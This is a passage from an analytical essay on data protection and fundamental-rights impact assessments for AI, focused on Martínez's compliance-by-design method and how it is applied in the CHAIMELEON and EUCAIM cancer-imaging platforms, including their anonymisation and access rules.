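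Alessandro Mantelero, a professor of civil law at the Polytechnic University of Turin, argues that DPIAs are too narrow even when an AI system uses personal data. In his view, the models that regulators recommend focus on data quality, security and the allocation of tasks. Article 35 refers to people's rights and freedoms in general, but these models do little to help organisations identify which rights are at stake. Specific harms such as discrimination or pressure on free thought are then overlooked because they are folded into a broad idea of data protection.

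Mantelero illustrates this with Hello Barbie, a talking doll that used AI to choose its replies to children from about 8,000 lines. Recording children's conversations is an obvious data protection risk. He also examines the values in the doll's replies, which may influence what a child thinks and which few parents could check in advance. His alternative assesses each right separately. It counts the number of people exposed as part of likelihood and the effort needed to undo the harm as part of severity, so it also corrects part of Martínez's grid.

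Martínez could fairly reply that he borrows the method of data protection without its limits. His lawyer starts with all the law that applies to the project, and the bank's team would look for discrimination from the beginning. Regulators have also read the duty of data protection by design broadly. In *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments*, Dewitte (2024) reviewed 177 decisions on this duty and concluded that it serves as a proxy for a fundamental rights impact assessment.

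Mantelero's criticism still applies to the detail of the 2019 article. Martínez himself calls his list of gains and losses for each right a small mental experiment rather than a systematic exercise. A developer would learn from him that every right matters, but would need something like Mantelero's method to assess each one.

### Whether assessments change designs

Dewitte's review covers decisions by 26 authorities in 24 countries, up to the end of 2023. He grouped them by the measures the authorities found lacking, and the largest group involved missing or inadequate risk assessments. In one case, Ireland's regulator found that Facebook's Irish company had not properly considered the risks to children when Instagram published the contact details of those who switched to business accounts. A proper assessment of those risks might well have led to a different default setting. But these cases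 all reached a regulator, so they can't show how often an assessment improves a product.

Research inside organisations is on a much smaller scale. García-Sotoca Barreda (2025) used interviews and internal rules to study how one organisation introduced a system for managing risks to people's rights, and made recommendations based on the case. In Catalonia, the data protection authority APDCAT presented a FRIA method developed under Mantelero's direction and applied to four real cases: predicting school dropout and learning outcomes, managing staff, treating cancer using medical images, and a voice assistant for older people. Assessors rated the risk before and after the safeguards, which shows that organisations can use the method on real systems.

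A lower score is still the assessors' own estimate, and the data protection officers who took part had also helped develop the method. Stronger evidence would come from comparing the designs of many products before and after assessment, and counting the harms once people were using them.

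## The method applied to cancer images for AI research

Martínez has applied his method in the cancer-imaging project CHAIMELEON and its successor EUCAIM. A model that detects tumours has to be trained on scans from many hospitals and many kinds of machine. Hospitals keep those scans in separate archives, and each country adds its own rules on health data to the GDPR. Martínez had to turn compliance by design into contracts, forms and technical requirements that a radiology department could follow.

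### From CHAIMELEON to EUCAIM

CHAIMELEON began in September 2020 with 18 partners from nine countries, who set out to build a shared repository of lung, breast, prostate and colorectal cancer images. *CHAIMELEON Project* (Martí-Bonmatí, Miguel et al., 2022), a design paper that Martínez co-wrote, describes a repository based on legal compliance and on privacy and security by design and by default. The consortium's data protection officer (DPO), whom the paper doesn't name, carried out a risk analysis and a DPIA. These covered security, ethics, breaches of regulation, the re-identification of patients and the possible effects of AI.

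The project's partners scheduled legal work early. They planned to settle the repository's legal operating model by month 12, one month before the hospitals started collecting data. They planned to check the completed design against the GDPR in month 18, after collection had begun but before the first prototype in month 24.

The team forecast nearly 40,000 cases. The project's final report, CORDIS's *Accelerating the lab to market transition of AI tools for cancer management*, gives a total of more than 20,000 and doesn't explain the difference. Legal obstacles, technical problems or the strict inclusion criteria may have kept the number down. The partners produced legal and ethical protocols for sharing data, and agreed to integrate their database and tools into EUCAIM.

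EUCAIM started in 2023 and builds on five earlier EU imaging projects, including CHAIMELEON. According to *Empowering cancer research in Europe* (Martí-Bonmatí, Blanquer and colleagues, 2025), which Martínez also co-authored, EUCAIM's designers wanted a platform "governed by law and ethics in all its dimensions". They listed a DPIA, a FRIA and the ALTAI questionnaire as the platform's starting points. Martínez then wrote the rules for joining, *EUCAIM's Legal Handbook for Data Protection Officers and Legal teams* (Martínez Martínez, 2025), and delivered them in September 2025.

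### One hospital's scans in EUCAIM

La Fe, a university hospital in Valencia, has prepared scans from its cancer drug trials for EUCAIM. Their route shows how the system works.

The hospital first has to collect documents. Its DPO must confirm that it obtained the scans lawfully and has a legal ground for sharing them. The hospital needs an ethics committee's approval, or evidence that national law doesn't require one, and must report any limits on reuse, such as patients who have opted out. It must also prove that the person signing can bind the hospital, because the doctor leading a study usually can't. Another question at La Fe was whether the scans belonged to the companies sponsoring the trials. According to Penadés Blasco and colleagues, the project's legal framework treated them as part of the patient's health record. La Fe's ethics committee approved an exemption from asking patients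 for consent.

The DPO then decides whether the hospital needs a DPIA, under rules that depend on how closely it wants to connect to EUCAIM.

La Fe removes identifiers in two stages. On a computer with restricted access, authorised staff replace the patient's name and record numbers with codes, some of which are hashes calculated from the original data. They delete other identifying data from the image file, discard screenshots and check some processed images by hand. The hospital's IT service temporarily keeps the list linking codes to patients. EUCAIM's software then gives each patient a new code, removes more data from the file and can search the picture itself for text such as a name.

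EUCAIM can test whether someone could still identify a patient from a dataset. Penadés Blasco and colleagues write that it returns the dataset for more work if any risk remains. However, the checklists in Martínez's handbook mark the re-identification assessment as "optional", and so does an online version, EUCAIM's *Annex*. This probably means that a hospital may skip its own test because EUCAIM reserves the right to run one. If so, the handbook should make that clear, since a hospital could easily read the checklist as permission to ignore the risk.

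The hospital's legal representative next signs one of two agreements. La Fe sends its trial scans to a central store, called a reference node, under a Data Transfer Agreement. A hospital that prefers to keep its scans on its own servers signs a Data Sharing Agreement and runs a federated node, which lets approved researchers send their analysis to the data. La Fe does this for its CHAIMELEON scans.

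Researchers can find the dataset in a public catalogue, but an access committee must approve their request before they use it. Their institution accepts EUCAIM's terms, and each user promises in writing to follow the security rules and not to identify anyone.

Researchers then work in a secure processing environment, a controlled computing space that records what they do. They can't download the scans, but with the committee's approval they can take out a model they have trained. Allowing this is a possible weak point. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The committee therefore needs to check what a model might reveal about the patients as well as who is asking for it.

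### The three tiers and the DPIA

EUCAIM divides data holders into three tiers. Martí-Bonmatí and colleagues define the tiers by what the platform can do with the data, and Martínez Martínez sets a DPIA rule for each.

| Tier | What researchers can do | DPIA rule for the data holder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a description of the dataset in the catalogue | The DPO decides; EUCAIM presumes that a DPIA is necessary unless the DPO reports otherwise |
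| 2 | Also search the dataset and see how many patients match | The same as Tier 1 |
| 3 | Also run analyses on the data through the federation | Compulsory; a hospital without one must help EUCAIM's staff to prepare it |

The presumption in the first two tiers is a good example of Martínez's method. Under the GDPR, an organisation that never considers whether it needs a DPIA may carry on without one until a regulator notices. To join EUCAIM at these tiers without one, it has to give a reason in writing. A DPO would find it hard to argue that sharing thousands of cancer scans isn't large-scale use of health data, for which Article 35 requires a DPIA.

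Hospitals that don't need a DPIA may have to provide a risk analysis, an independent audit or similar evidence instead. Researchers who use the data often don't need a DPIA either, because the handbook treats the data as anonymised and therefore outside the GDPR. Where the law doesn't require a DPIA for software, Martínez accepts a risk analysis focused on fundamental rights and security.

*Building trust and privacy in cross-border health data sharing* (Martínez Martínez, de Marco and colleagues, 2026) states that every technological component, AI algorithm or multicentre study integrated into EUCAIM undergoes a DPIA. The handbook, written six months earlier by the same lead author, doesn't require that. EUCAIM may have tightened its practice in between, or its staff may carry out assessments beyond those they ask of participants. But the article doesn't report how many DPIAs have been completed,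 and its account of the documents otherwise matches the handbook's. Until EUCAIM publishes that number, the handbook is the better guide to what a participant must do.

### What AI developers must provide

A company that wants to train a tumour-marking model in EUCAIM must first state how close its product is to the market. Martínez Martínez measures this with the Technology Readiness Level, a common scale from basic research to a working product. He also recommends, as he did in 2019, that researchers contact their own lawyers at the earliest stage.

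For a research model, he calls for a DPIA, an ALTAI evaluation and, where appropriate, a FRIA. This is more than the AI Act requires, because the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research and ALTAI is voluntary. His call for a DPIA is also hard to reconcile with the handbook's general rule that researchers using anonymised data may not need one. A developer would have to ask EUCAIM's legal team which rule applies, and the handbook requires the two sides' lawyers to work together.

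Before a model goes on the market, its developer must determine its risk level under the AI Act and provide evidence of security, human supervision and transparency. A notified body, an organisation authorised to certify products, may have to examine it. If the model is a medical device, EU law also requires a clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale.

Companies offering a finished product to EUCAIM's users must supply the certificates before EUCAIM installs it. They must explain what the product can and can't do, and resubmit it for review whenever they change it. If they keep the source code secret, they should propose an outside audit. They must also guarantee that the software won't be used to appropriate what researchers create on the platform.

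These conditions provide a way to keep out developers who ignore the law, which Martínez's 2019 article lacked. EUCAIM can require evidence before granting access, even while the AI Act's high-risk duties are postponed. But the conditions apply only to its platform, so a company that can get enough scans elsewhere doesn't have to accept them.

### De facto anonymisation

The arrangement depends on treating the scans as anonymous. If they are anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the researchers' work with them. If they are only pseudonymised, the researchers need a legal ground. Martínez Martínez and colleagues write that most countries then require explicit consent, and that Spain is one of the few exceptions. Asking thousands of former patients for consent would take a long time and leave gaps in the data.

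The authors call their solution "de facto anonymisation". They accept that absolute anonymity may be impossible, but argue that EUCAIM's safeguards are enough to meet the GDPR's test, so the data can count as anonymous for practical and legal purposes. Hospitals remove names, alter or generalise dates and, where necessary, remove facial features from head scans. Researchers can't export the images or combine them freely with other records. To identify a patient, they would have to make a disproportionate effort, get past the security controls and break the law.

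They blame data protection authorities for making a simpler solution unworkable. In their view, many authorities stress that nobody can fully anonymise health data instead of showing researchers a lawful way to use the data. They also complain that ethics committees and DPOs are defensive, although the handbook relies on DPOs for some of its most important decisions. But the article names no authority that blocked a medical project, and the only source it cites for the charge against authorities is a court judgment about a bank's shareholders and creditors.

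The obvious objection is that the scans remain pseudonymised. Limiting who can study the data doesn't change the data. La Fe still has the original scans, so it could compare an "anonymous" image with its archive and find the patient. The hospital can also reproduce the link because its first set of codes stays the same when it submits the same patient again. British research environments use similar controls and, according to the paper, describe their data as pseudonymised.

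Martínez Martínez and colleagues concede that their approach "remains controversial and inevitably carries some risks", and that some authorities doubt any claim to have anonymised medical images. As a fallback, they cite the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation of 2025 that lets researchers use pseudonymised health data in secure environments without consent. The regulation can't yet replace the argument that the data are anonymous, because most of its rules on research don't apply until March 2029. Researchers will then need a permit from a public body. The handbook is more careful, requiring the consortium to approve any sharing of pseudonymised data case by case.

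### The law on identifiability

The judgment that the authors cite supports their position more than their critics'. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the key to the codes. The EU's data protection supervisor held that the comments were still personal data when Deloitte received them.

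In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in *EDPS v SRB*, that whether pseudonymised data are personal data can depend on whether the person holding them has a realistic way to identify someone. The Single Resolution Board could identify the people whose comments it passed to Deloitte, so it had to judge its duty to tell them about Deloitte from its own position, even though Deloitte saw codes instead of names.

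Applied to EUCAIM, the ruling supports treating the scans as anonymous for an outside researcher who has no key, no other records to compare them with and no means of export. It doesn't make them anonymous for La Fe. The hospital already knows the patients and poses little danger to them, but the GDPR still requires it to have a legal ground for preparing and sharing the scans and to tell patients what it does with their data. This matters most in a federated node, where the analysis runs on the hospital's own servers.

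EUCAIM also has no legal personality separate from its partners, some of which are hospitals that supply the data. This makes it harder to distinguish the sender from the recipient than it was with the Board and Deloitte. The term "de facto anonymisation" is therefore defensible when it describes what a particular researcher can do, but it is misleading when applied to the dataset itself.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR. Under the proposed definition, information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no realistic means of identifying the person. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the present definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance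 on Digital Omnibus*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled many amendments. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 of these, on data protection and online privacy, for its *Ranking* (2026). For now the definition is unchanged, and EUCAIM has to rely on the Court's interpretation.

### What the projects have reported

When the 2026 article was written, EUCAIM held 83 datasets from 106,968 people, with more than 10 million images. It had 203 registered users from 16 countries. Its targets were over 100,000 patients and 60 million images, so it had reached the first but only about a sixth of the second. The article also describes 167 data holders, in one place as interested in joining and in another as current members, so that figure is a poor measure of how many hospitals take part.

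La Fe identified 12,484 imaging studies for EUCAIM and fully processed 10,892 of them, or 87%, from 6,105 patients.

| Source of the scans | Studies identified | Studies processed |
|---|---|---|
| PRIMAGE, a completed project on childhood cancer | 878 | 878 |
| CHAIMELEON | 5,346 | 5,346 |
| Cancer drug trials | 6,260 | 4,668 |

All the unprocessed studies came from the drug trials, where La Fe had to deal with ownership questions and sponsor agreements. Penadés Blasco and colleagues don't say how many studies were held up for that reason. They report that ethics approvals often needed substantial revision, that checking images by hand slowed the work, and that standard templates later sped up approvals. They also give an "efficiency" of 98.6% for their processing but don't define the term, so the figure means little.

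These numbers measure uptake and throughput. They show that a large hospital can get thousands of scans through the legal and technical steps, which is an achievement given how often such projects stall. They don't measure privacy. To measure that, outside experts would have to try to identify patients and publish how often they succeeded. The numbers don't measure public trust either, despite the title of the 2026 article, because nobody asked patients what they thought. The number of users is also a poor measure of research, since someone can register without ever receiving access to a scan.

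Martínez Martínez and colleagues state that they base their article on their own work designing and running EUCAIM. They write that early DPIAs were critical in avoiding late redesign of technical components, which is the main benefit Martínez's method is meant to bring. This is plausible, and they were in a position to see it happen, but they describe no component that an assessment changed and have no similar project without early DPIAs to compare with theirs.

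They say more about the drawbacks. Secure environments need specialised staff, national rules delay approvals, and the contracts place a substantial burden on the institutions that join. Smaller research centres with few lawyers may be slower to take part even when their technology is ready. Martínez had the same worry about small AI companies. In EUCAIM, such delays also affect the data, because a model trained mostly on scans from large hospitals may work less well for patients treated elsewhere.
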